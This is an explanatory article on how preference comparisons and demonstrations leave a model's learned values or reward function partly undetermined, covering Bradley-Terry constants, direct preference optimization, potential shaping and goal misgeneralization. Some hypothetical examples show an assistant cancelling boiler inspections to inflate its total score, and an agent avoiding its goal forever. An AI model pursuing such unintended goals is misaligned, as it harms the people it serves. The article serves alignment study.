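# What preference and instruction data determine about a model's values, and what they leave open

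## What it means for training data to determine a value

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it further to act as an assistant that follows instructions, turns down some requests and weighs considerations such as honesty and safety against each other. Much of this further training uses examples of behaviour. A demonstration pairs an instruction with one good answer. A comparison pairs an instruction with two answers and records which a judge preferred.

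Companies rely on this training to give models values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the goal of post-training, the work that follows the first large stage of training, as an assistant that behaves in line with the values in Claude's constitution. The constitution is a document on how the model should act. But a set of examples usually fits more than one value, and those values can call for different behaviour in situations the examples don't cover.

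Here, a model's value is whatever its choices favour across situations, such as safety over speed or the customer's interest over the seller's. Calling this a value implies nothing about how the network stores it. Lambert warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; version from November 2026) that reinforcement-learning researchers also use "value" to mean a numerical estimate of future reward.

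### The stages of training

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published the data for every stage of their training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then midtraining on 100 billion, then a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training then uses much smaller datasets for fine-tuning on demonstrations, preference tuning on comparisons, and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses part of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 comparison pairs.

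A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always mean answering a question. Lambert explains that a model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Fine-tuning on demonstrations still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text is now instructions followed by good answers, so the model learns to answer.

Traditionally, comparisons are used to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established this pattern at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked model-written answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict their preferences. Such reward models usually assume the Bradley-Terry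 model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. No contractor had seen these answers, so their scores depended on how the reward model generalized from the contractors' rankings.

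Training methods have since become more varied. The developers of Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Their reinforcement learning relies heavily on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and then teach one final model to match them. Each of these methods still works from a limited set of examples, so the basic issue remains.

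Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any intermediate phase, typically on more specialized data than pretraining, and longer than fine-tuning. Developers mostly use midtraining to teach skills such as coding and mathematics, but they can also use it to train the model on documents about rules or motives, in the hope of changing what it later learns from demonstrations.

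### What a comparison records

In a typical interface, a worker sees a conversation and two possible replies, and marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have an even number of steps to prevent ties. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain "A over B" before training. Lambert also writes that a small contract of around $500,000 might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early material thrown out for poor quality. Language models now write most demonstrations. Comparisons come from both people and models, and Anthropic still engages crowd workers for what it calls "preference selection".

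The preferred answer may not be a good one, because both answers may be wrong and the worker picks the less bad. The worker's reason for the choice also tends to be lost before training, which causes most of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024) note informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can do the same thing for different reasons, so an observer can explain the same behaviour in several ways.

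### Identification, with a small example

Suppose a housing association wants an assistant that decides which of two repair requests to handle first. The association has three recorded choices, and a new pair of requests arrives.

| Pair | One request | The other request | Handled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare live wire, frantic message | Sticking door, calm message | Live wire |
| 2 | Cracked tile, calm message | Water running into a fuse box, frantic message | Fuse box |
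| 3 | Collapsed stair, frantic message | Faded paint, calm message | Stair |
| New | Smell of gas, calm message | Dripping tap, frantic message | No record |

Two values that fit the three records are "the more dangerous fault first" and "the more alarmed tenant first". They order the new pair differently, which affects how soon the tenant with the gas leak gets help.

A candidate value is any value that fits the training data. The data determines a value, or some aspect of one, when it is the same across all the candidates. In this example, all the candidates put the live wire before the door, but they differ on the gas.

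*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea for reward functions, which assign a number to each thing an agent might do. The paper treats a data source as a function *f* that turns a true reward function *R*\* into data. A reasonable learning method may arrive at any reward function *R* for which *f*(*R*) = *f*(*R*\*). If several reward functions satisfy this equation, the data only partly identifies the true one.

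In the housing example, let the reward for handling a request first be *a* × danger + *b* × alarm, where danger and alarm are each 1 or 0. In all three recorded pairs, the chosen request scores *a* + *b* and the other scores 0, so the data constrains only the sum *a* + *b*. Four candidates with the same sum therefore make the records equally likely: the danger value (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), the alarm value (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), an even split (*a* = *b* = 0.5), and the combination *a* = 3, *b* = −2, which penalizes tenants for sounding frantic. In the new pair, the gas leak scores *a* and the tap scores *b*. The gas leak scores higher under the danger value, the tap scores higher under the alarm value, the two tie under the even split, and the gas leak scores much higher under the last combination.

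### Two senses of invariance

Researchers use the word "invariance" for two things that are easily confused. An invariance of the data is a change to the value or reward function that leaves the training data exactly as likely as before, such as moving weight from *a* to *b* while keeping their sum fixed. An invariance of the behaviour is a feature of the situation that should not affect what the model chooses. For example, the housing association presumably wants its assistant to ignore tone, which means *b* = 0 in the formula.

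An invariance of the data is a gap in the evidence, while an invariance of the behaviour is something the developers want from the model. The three records do not settle whether the assistant's behaviour is invariant, because they fit any value of *b*, provided *a* makes up the difference. Tone here is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the right answer in training but does not make it right.

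Different records would determine *b*. Suppose judges saw two equally dangerous faults, one reported calmly and the other frantically, and split evenly over which should come first. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, an even split means equal reward, which here requires *b* = 0.

### Three sources of ambiguity

Some changes to a value are undetectable even with unlimited data from a single source. Suppose a reward model adds ten points to every answer to one particular prompt. Because judges only compare answers to the same prompt, the ten points cancel, and no number of further comparisons can reveal them. Skalse and colleagues study this kind of ambiguity, which remains even when the learner has all the data a source could supply. Only a different source of data can resolve it. They prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something the other leaves open,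 but they add that most common sources leave similar things open.

The housing records have a different problem, which is poor coverage. Coverage is the range of situations and combinations of features that occur in the training data. Danger and alarm always occurred together in these records, so a million more pairs of the same sort would change nothing. A single pair setting the calm gas report against the frantic complaint about a tap would help at once. Such a pair is a distinguishing example, meaning a training example on which two candidate values prescribe different behaviour. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) separates two forms of the coverage problem. Training may leave out whole kinds of situation that the model will meet later, or it may include the right kind of situation and still fail to separate two motives. A developer who has left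 out gas leaks altogether needs to add new topics, while one whose gas reports are all frantic needs new combinations of features, such as calm reports of gas leaks.

Distinguishing examples can also be present but too rare to steer training. Suppose the association collects 10,000 pairs, and in 50 of them the calmer tenant has the more dangerous fault. A model that always favors the more alarmed tenant gets 99.5% of the pairs right, so if training stops at 99%, it can finish without correcting the wrong value. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score training may finish, with scores running from 0 to 1. Pursuing the wrong goal lowers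 the score by at most 1 in each distinguishing situation, and so lowers the average by at most α. If α is no larger than ε, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as successfully trained.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. In the team's experiments with simulated mice in mazes, standard training produced goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations, when too few training mazes distinguished that goal from the intended one. Avoiding it took roughly 10% distinguishing mazes in two of the tasks, while 1% was enough in a third. Baines and colleagues found that replacing 2% of a language model's otherwise ambiguous demonstrations could reverse its preference. None of these figures is a general safety margin, because the share of distinguishing examples needed seems to depend on the task, the training method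 and the model's starting point.

### Why the model ends up with one value anyway

Training produces only one of the networks that could fit the data, and that network will respond to the gas leak in some way. If the data leaves the response open, it is determined by inductive bias, which is the tendency of a training method and its starting model to reach some fitting solutions rather than others.

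Part of this bias comes from the starting model. Pretraining text contains many warnings about gas, which may make the danger value easier to learn, and developers can also use midtraining to bias the model deliberately. Reinforcement learning usually preserves some of the starting model's bias, because developers add a penalty for moving far from that model.

Another part appears to be a preference for simple solutions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that networks with equal training performance can work in different ways inside and therefore generalize differently. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, in which each solution has an approximate cost

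*n* × loss + λ × log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, loss is the average error per example, and λ measures the complexity of the solution. The solution with the lower cost is the more probable one. When two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one wins however much data there is.

A simpler solution can be favored over one that fits the data better until the dataset is large enough. Suppose one example in a thousand distinguishes two values, the simpler value has one unit of extra loss on each such example, and its λ is lower by 10. With *n* examples, its disadvantage is 0.001 × *n* and its advantage is 10 × log *n*. The advantage is larger until *n* reaches about 117,000. With these invented numbers, a developer who has 50,000 examples, about 50 of which distinguish the two values, should still expect the wrong value.

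It is uncertain how far this applies to real training. The formula describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible networks by their probability, while ordinary training follows a single path through them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap and regard the theory as a useful guide. It is also unclear which value is simpler. An alarmed tone shows in a few words and punctuation marks, while recognizing danger requires some knowledge of wiring and gas, but a pretrained model already has that knowledge.

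### When ambiguity does no harm

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If every dangerous fault that the association hears about arrives with a frantic message, the assistant will make the same choices whether it has the danger value or the alarm value, so nobody needs to know which one it has. A use of the learned reward has what Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity tolerance if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. The ten extra points on one prompt are harmless when the reward model ranks answers to that prompt, but not when someone uses the scores to pick the best answers across many prompts.

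An ambiguity in the learned reward that was tolerable can also start to matter when circumstances change. Suppose a repairer who calls without an appointment finds the tenant at home half the time. Someone who watches only the dispatcher's decisions can learn, at best, what a visit is worth on average. One reward function gives 10 for finding the tenant in and 0 for finding nobody, and another gives 4 and 6. Under both, a visit is worth 5 on average, which beats telephone advice worth 4.8. Now the association starts sending reminders, and tenants are in 90% of the time. A visit is then worth 9 under the first function but only 4.2 under the second, which is less than telephone advice. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result, that when rewards may depend on outcomes in this way, a learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the chances of those outcomes differ between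 training and use. They add that if the new setting consists mostly of situations that could not arise in the old one, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

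## What pairwise comparisons reveal about a reward function

Even if judges compared every pair of answers to every prompt an unlimited number of times, and their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the comparisons would still leave part of the reward function undetermined. A short calculation shows which part.

### Differences within a prompt

Write *r*(*x*, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt *x*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

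*P* = exp(*r*(*x*, A)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, A)) + exp(*r*(*x*, B))].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*(*x*, A)) gives

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B).

The two rewards now appear only as a difference, *d*. Solving for it gives *d* = log(*P* / (1 − *P*)). If judges prefer A 73% of the time, the difference is log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. Rewards of 3 and 2 fit this result, as do 103 and 102, or −5 and −6.

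If judges also prefer B to C 73% of the time, then A's reward is 2 above C's, and the model predicts that 88% of judgments will favor A over C. With enough comparisons, the rewards of all answers to the prompt are determined except for a constant added to all of them. Each prompt has its own constant, like the ten extra points in the previous section, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 constants open.

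Developers can fix these constants by convention. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that earlier work shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero on each prompt. This reduces the variance of the rewards but adds no information about whether the answers to one prompt are better than those to another.

### The same freedom in direct preference optimization

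Direct preference optimization does without a separate reward model, but it leaves the same constants open. The derivation starts from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on a reward model, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best possible model under this aim gives answer *y* the probability

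π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*),

where π_ref is the reference model and *Z*(*x*) is whatever total makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The training method therefore leaves it out and avoids estimating *Z*(*x*), which takes a lot of computation because it is a sum over all possible answers.

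For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and β is 1. With rewards of 3 and 2, the trained model gives the answers probabilities of 73% and 27%. Rewards of 103 and 102 make *Z*(*x*) larger by a factor of exp(100) but lead to the same probabilities. If we recover the rewards by taking the logarithm of each answer's trained probability divided by its reference probability, we get 0.38 and −0.62, which also differ by 1.

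Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities and the same best model under the penalty. The missing constants therefore don't matter for a model that receives a prompt and answers it.

### When the missing constants matter

The constants start to matter when a system can influence which situations it will face. Suppose the housing association's assistant also schedules boiler inspections, which prevent gas leaks. Judges have compared two responses to a gas leak and, separately, two responses to a dripping tap. The following rewards fit their choices:

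| Report | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Gas leak | 103 | 102 |
| Dripping tap | 3 | 2 |

With these rewards, the assistant handles each report correctly once it arrives. But a badly handled gas leak scores far more than a well-handled tap, so an assistant that maximizes its total score over a year would cancel the inspections. The comparisons provide no evidence against this reward function, because each one is between two responses to the same report.

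Adding a constant to the reward at every step of a task can do similar damage. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple maze in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every step, the agent gains one point per step instead, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between stretches of equal length cannot reveal the change, since both stretches gain the same amount. In the paper's experiments on tasks that end at a goal, the standard method performed disastrously without a workaround. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often make every task run for a fixed number of steps.

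Knox and colleagues also point out that comparisons for language models usually treat a whole answer as one step. They therefore carry no information about the discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. A developer who wants an assistant to plan over many turns has to choose the discount factor some other way.

### Potential shaping

Tasks with several steps allow subtler changes. Suppose a repair can start immediately or after an inspection, and a reward is worth 0.9 times as much if it comes one step later.

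| Step or route | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Report to inspection | 0 | 90 |
| Inspection to repair | 10 | −90 |
| Report straight to repair | 8 | 8 |
| Total by way of inspection | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9 |
| Total by the direct route | 8 | 8 |

Both functions give the same totals, and so the same choices, even though the second seems to reward inspections and penalize repairs. The second function adds reward when the job enters the inspected state and subtracts a larger amount when the job leaves, to make up for the delay.

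This is an example of potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(*s*) to each state *s*, with zero for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. In the table, Φ is 100 for the inspected state and zero elsewhere. The constant for each prompt is the one-step case. The prompt is the starting state, the answer ends the task, and adding a constant *c* corresponds to Φ = −*c* for that prompt.

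### What each source of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues turn the test of ambiguity tolerance from the previous section into a way of ranking data sources. A use tolerates the ambiguity of a source if any two reward functions that produce identical data also give identical results in that use. With *f* for the source and *g* for the use, *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) must imply *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂). For Bradley-Terry comparisons, choosing the best answer to a given prompt passes this test, but choosing which prompts to bring about fails it. Further processing cannot reduce the ambiguity, because anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous.

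The theorems assume unlimited data from one environment whose workings the learner knows. A trajectory is a complete run through that environment, a fragment is a finite stretch of a trajectory, and a transition is a single step. Comparisons are "noisy" if the judge's choice probabilities follow the logistic formula applied to total discounted reward, and "noiseless" if the judge always picks the higher total. The table lists the changes to the reward function that each data source cannot reveal.

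| Data | Changes the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of possible fragments | Any change to the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of possible trajectories from starting states | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of possible fragments | At least multiplication by a positive number and changes to impossible transitions; at most changes that preserve the order of single-step rewards and keep zero at zero, plus changes to impossible transitions |
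| Noiseless comparisons of possible trajectories from starting states | At least potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, multiplication by a positive number, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over such trajectories | Exactly the changes listed in the row above |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes better actions with exponentially higher probability | Potential shaping; moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same |
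| The policy of an optimal demonstrator, who takes every optimal action with some probability | Any change that leaves the optimal actions in every state the same |

For noiseless comparisons of fragments, the paper proves that some environments reach the lower bound and others reach the upper bound. For noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories, it proves only the lower bound, so the comparisons may also fail to detect further changes to the reward function.

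The repair example shows why fragments are more informative than complete runs. Both reward functions give 9 and 8 for the two complete routes. But a judge who compares only the final step of the inspection route with the direct repair would prefer the final step under the first function (10 against 8) and the direct repair under the second (−90 against 8).

The row on noisy comparisons of trajectories also suggests a partial remedy for language models. Those comparisons may pair runs from different starting states, so they leave only one constant undetermined across all starting states. Comparisons for language models keep the prompt the same, so they leave one constant undetermined for each prompt. Asking judges which of two conversations on different subjects went better would fix these constants relative to one another, if judges can answer such questions consistently.

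Demonstrations leave more of the reward function undetermined than most comparisons do. This rarely matters if the only aim is to find an optimal policy in the same environment, because nearly every source in the table determines what an optimal policy would do. Skalse and colleagues identify noiseless comparisons as the exception.

### Why mistakes are informative

A judge who never errs reveals less about a reward function than one who sometimes does. An example from Knox and colleagues explains why. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss worth −10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. In both cases, a judge who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above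 the loss, so the comparisons cannot show whether the agent should gamble.

Under the logistic formula, we can calculate the size of the difference from the error rate. A judge would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to a win worth 11 in about 2 of every 100,000 comparisons, and to a win worth 9 in about 12 of every 100,000. With unlimited data, we could tell these rates apart and answer the question.

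No real dataset could measure error rates that small, and there is little reason to think people's rare mistakes follow a logistic curve so exactly. Skalse and colleagues likewise say that their theorems depend heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data. To learn whether a gamble is worth taking, it is more practical to ask judges about the gamble itself, as in the lottery comparisons in the table.

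### What the judge is comparing

The theorems on comparisons assume that judges compare options by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each option. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge by something else. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

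Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the choices within a stretch of behavior fall short of the best available ones. They prove that unlimited preferences based on regret, with or without noise, determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Partial return does not guarantee this when judges are noiseless, when runs can vary in length, or when each option is a single step and the discount factor is unknown.

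To see which model describes people better, the team taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game with known rewards, then asked them to compare short stretches of play. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model was clearly better, but neither was good. On geometric average, the regret model gave the choice people actually made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. When the team used each model to learn reward functions from these preferences, both led to near-optimal play with large datasets, but regret did so more often with small ones.

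The partial-return and regret models coincide when judges compare two complete answers to the same prompt and the conversation ends there, but they differ if it continues. Suppose judges prefer a clarifying question to an immediate guess. Both models can account for the same recorded preference. Under the partial-return model, the question has value in itself, so an assistant that maximizes total reward over a conversation might ask one question after another. Under the regret model, the question was good because of the answer it made possible, and a second question might waste time.

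Judges may also have no preference that a single number could express. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue that it is rational to decline to choose between options that are each better on a different objective, such as a fast drive and a safe one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, their paper, proposes recording "incomparable" as a separate label. When judges must choose, as in an ordinary dataset, they may split evenly between such options, and the Bradley-Terry model then assigns the options equal reward. An even split can also come from two groups of judges who firmly disagree.

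### Small errors in the model of the chooser

Any assumed model of the chooser will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this for learning from demonstrations, with mostly discouraging results. It measures the distance between two reward functions, which is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart.

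Their theorem on discounting shows that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard methods cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. In the repair example, the two reward functions in that table produce identical behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.95, the inspection route is worth 9.5 under the first function, which is still better than the direct route. Under the second, it is worth 90 − 0.95 × 90 = 4.5, and the direct route is better. An observer who sees choices made at 0.9 and interprets them at 0.95 will settle on one reward function, which will be badly wrong for at least one of the two people who could have made those choices.

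The paper proves a parallel result for errors about how the environment responds to actions. It also proves that reward functions with nearly opposite rankings can produce very similar behaviour. For example, someone who slightly likes an outcome behaves almost like someone who slightly dislikes it. Ruling out small rewards doesn't prevent this, because potential shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without changing any choice.

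These are worst-case results, so a single contrived pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that a probabilistic analysis, or a narrower set of plausible reward functions, might give more favorable results. A wrong assumption about how noisy a Boltzmann-rational chooser is does no harm, because it does not affect the inferred ranking of policies. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the same error only multiplies all the reward differences by the same positive number.

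### Separating preferences from mistakes

The chooser's habits of error can't be learned from the data without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same behaviour.

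The dispatcher who sent help to the live wire, the fuse box and the collapsed stair may want tenants to be safe and be good at achieving it. The same choices would fit a dispatcher who wants tenants to come to harm but is so confused that they do the opposite every time, or one who wants nothing and acts from habit. Watching more decisions wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the argument assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

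When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Given a planner and a reward function that together explain the behaviour, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair explains the same behaviour and its program is only slightly longer, so one cannot use simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite.

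Some absurd explanations are also about as short as any explanation can be. One gives the person no preferences and a planner that always outputs the observed behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person happens to do, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible account also has to specify biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. The paper concludes that the sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The proofs about the absurd explanations and the reversed sign are firmer, although they assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing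 a sign are short.

The same reversal is possible with comparisons. If we replace every reward with its negative and suppose that judges tend to pick the answer with the lower reward, the predicted preferences stay the same. The Bradley-Terry model excludes this possibility only because it assumes that judges tend to pick the answer with the higher reward.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

That assumption is very plausible, which is the natural reply to the impossibility argument. People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs cannot be learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak normative assumptions, with enough data, will let a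 learner infer the rest.

If judges pick the better of two answers more than half the time, then a 73% preference for A over B shows that A is better, whatever the shape of the noise. This weak assumption is enough to rank the answers to a prompt. The logistic formula is a stronger assumption, needed only to conclude that A's reward is about 1 higher than B's.

Detailed assumptions about people's errors can help further. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that people's irrationality carries information about what they want, provided the learner models it correctly. For instance, if someone is known to neglect the future, a sacrifice today for a distant benefit is strong evidence that they care about that benefit. The paper also finds that wrongly assuming rationality can be worse than learning nothing from the behaviour. In their longer study of the subject, Skalse and Abate cite the paper's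 experiments as evidence that the error in the inferred reward can shrink as the model of the person improves, which is more encouraging than their own worst-case theorems.

A narrower set is useful only if it still contains the true reward function. A developer could fix all the per-prompt constants by assuming that a blank reply is worth zero on every prompt and including blank replies in the comparisons. But a blank reply is presumably much worse when the user reports gas than when the user reports a dripping tap. In that case the assumption excludes the true reward function, and more comparisons within each prompt would never reveal the error.

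## Preference data in which good qualities occur together

The theorems on comparisons assume unlimited data. A real dataset covers a tiny share of the answers a model could write, so a reward model mostly scores text no judge has seen. Scoring this text is hard when good qualities occur together in the training data. For example, a truthful answer usually also follows the instructions. If few training answers have one quality without the other, the comparisons provide little evidence about which matters more.

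### Conditions for predicting unseen preferences

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a problem of causal inference, like predicting how a patient would respond to a drug they never took. The "treatment" is a prompt with two answers, and the outcome is the annotator's choice between them. Each annotator sees only a few of the possible treatments. Four conditions together are enough to predict the unobserved choices.

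Consistency means that the recorded label is the annotator's choice between the exact texts in the dataset. If the interface cut off the end of a long answer, the annotator would have judged a different text from the one in the dataset.

No confounding means that who judges a pair is independent of what the pair contains. In an example from the paper, medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. If the dataset doesn't record who is an expert, a reward model may learn that everyone who asks about those topics wants jargon.

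Causal inference normally also requires every treatment to have some chance of occurring, which can't realistically be met for text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore work with latent features, which are unlabelled properties of the text such as accuracy or tone. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of these features determines the reward, so two answers to the same prompt are equally good if they match on every feature in the set. The set has to include features of the prompt, because a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, and a reward model that ignores the task can't score length correctly.

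Latent positivity means that every combination of the relevant features can occur. Data can easily violate this condition. Complete answers tend to be long, so few answers are both complete and succinct, and questions about work tend to get formal replies. The housing association's records violate the condition outright, because they include no calm tenant reporting a dangerous fault.

When all four conditions hold, the chance that people prefer one unseen answer to another equals the share who made the same choice in training pairs with the same features. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Data from several sources, in which the features correlate to different degrees, can sometimes compensate when a condition fails. In practice, the reward model also has to learn the features from the text, and it may learn a spurious one instead.

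### Truthfulness against instruction-following

To measure the cost of poor coverage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers with AI-generated scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They defined the true reward as

*r* = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

and labelled each pair of answers by this formula. The reward models saw only the texts and the labels.

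The team built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, selecting pairs so that an answer's advantage in truthfulness correlated to a chosen degree with its advantage in instruction-following. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on conflicting pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Approximate share of conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy on pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
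|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column comes from a formula in the paper, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The formula assumes normally distributed differences, so it only approximates the real data.

A developer who tested on familiar data would see accuracy fall by less than 2 points and might not suspect a problem. On conflicting pairs, the model's advantage over guessing falls by almost half, from 14.5 points to 7.8. Correlation explains only part of the gap between the last two columns. Even with no correlation in training, accuracy is about 5 points lower on conflicting pairs, probably because the two qualities partly cancel and leave the answers with similar rewards. The higher correlations are realistic, since the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is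 0.63.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical difficulty, not a strict failure of identification. Conflicting pairs still occur at a correlation of 0.9, so unlimited data would determine the weights. But with finite data, few pairs can correct a wrong weighting. Under the same normal approximation, a reward model that weighs the two qualities equally disagrees with the true reward on about 15% of pairs when the correlation is 0, but on under 4% when it is 0.9. That leaves roughly 550 of the 15,000 pairs to correct the error, and in all of them the two responses have similar true rewards.

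### When the annotator's objective goes with the prompt

In the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and the prompts were mostly ordinary requests. In the harmlessness part, they chose the less harmful answer, and most prompts were attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. The annotator's objective is therefore a confounder, because it affects both the prompt and the choice.

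Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, noticed that reward models trained on both parts could use the prompt to identify which objective to apply. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite objective. The new labels are noisy. When GPT-3.5 applied the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, although Anthropic's researchers agreed with them at a similar rate.

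Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the extended dataset to ask what a judge of helpfulness would prefer on a prompt designed to elicit harm, and the reverse. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, in which the objective matched the type of prompt in 50% to 100% of cases. The reward models received the objective as an input but not the prompt type. The team compared three architectures:

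- The base model feeds the text and the objective into a single network.
- The multihead model turns the text into one set of features, which two separate output networks then score, one for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared features, while training adjusts the features to make it fail. The aim is to stop the features from recording the type of prompt.

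The table gives their accuracy on mismatched cases, where the objective and the type of prompt differ.

| Share of training cases that match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Architecture matters when the training data includes some mismatched cases. With 10% mismatched cases, the adversarial model beats the base model by 3 points. With none, all three models score below 55%, even though the multihead and adversarial models score about 68% on matched cases.

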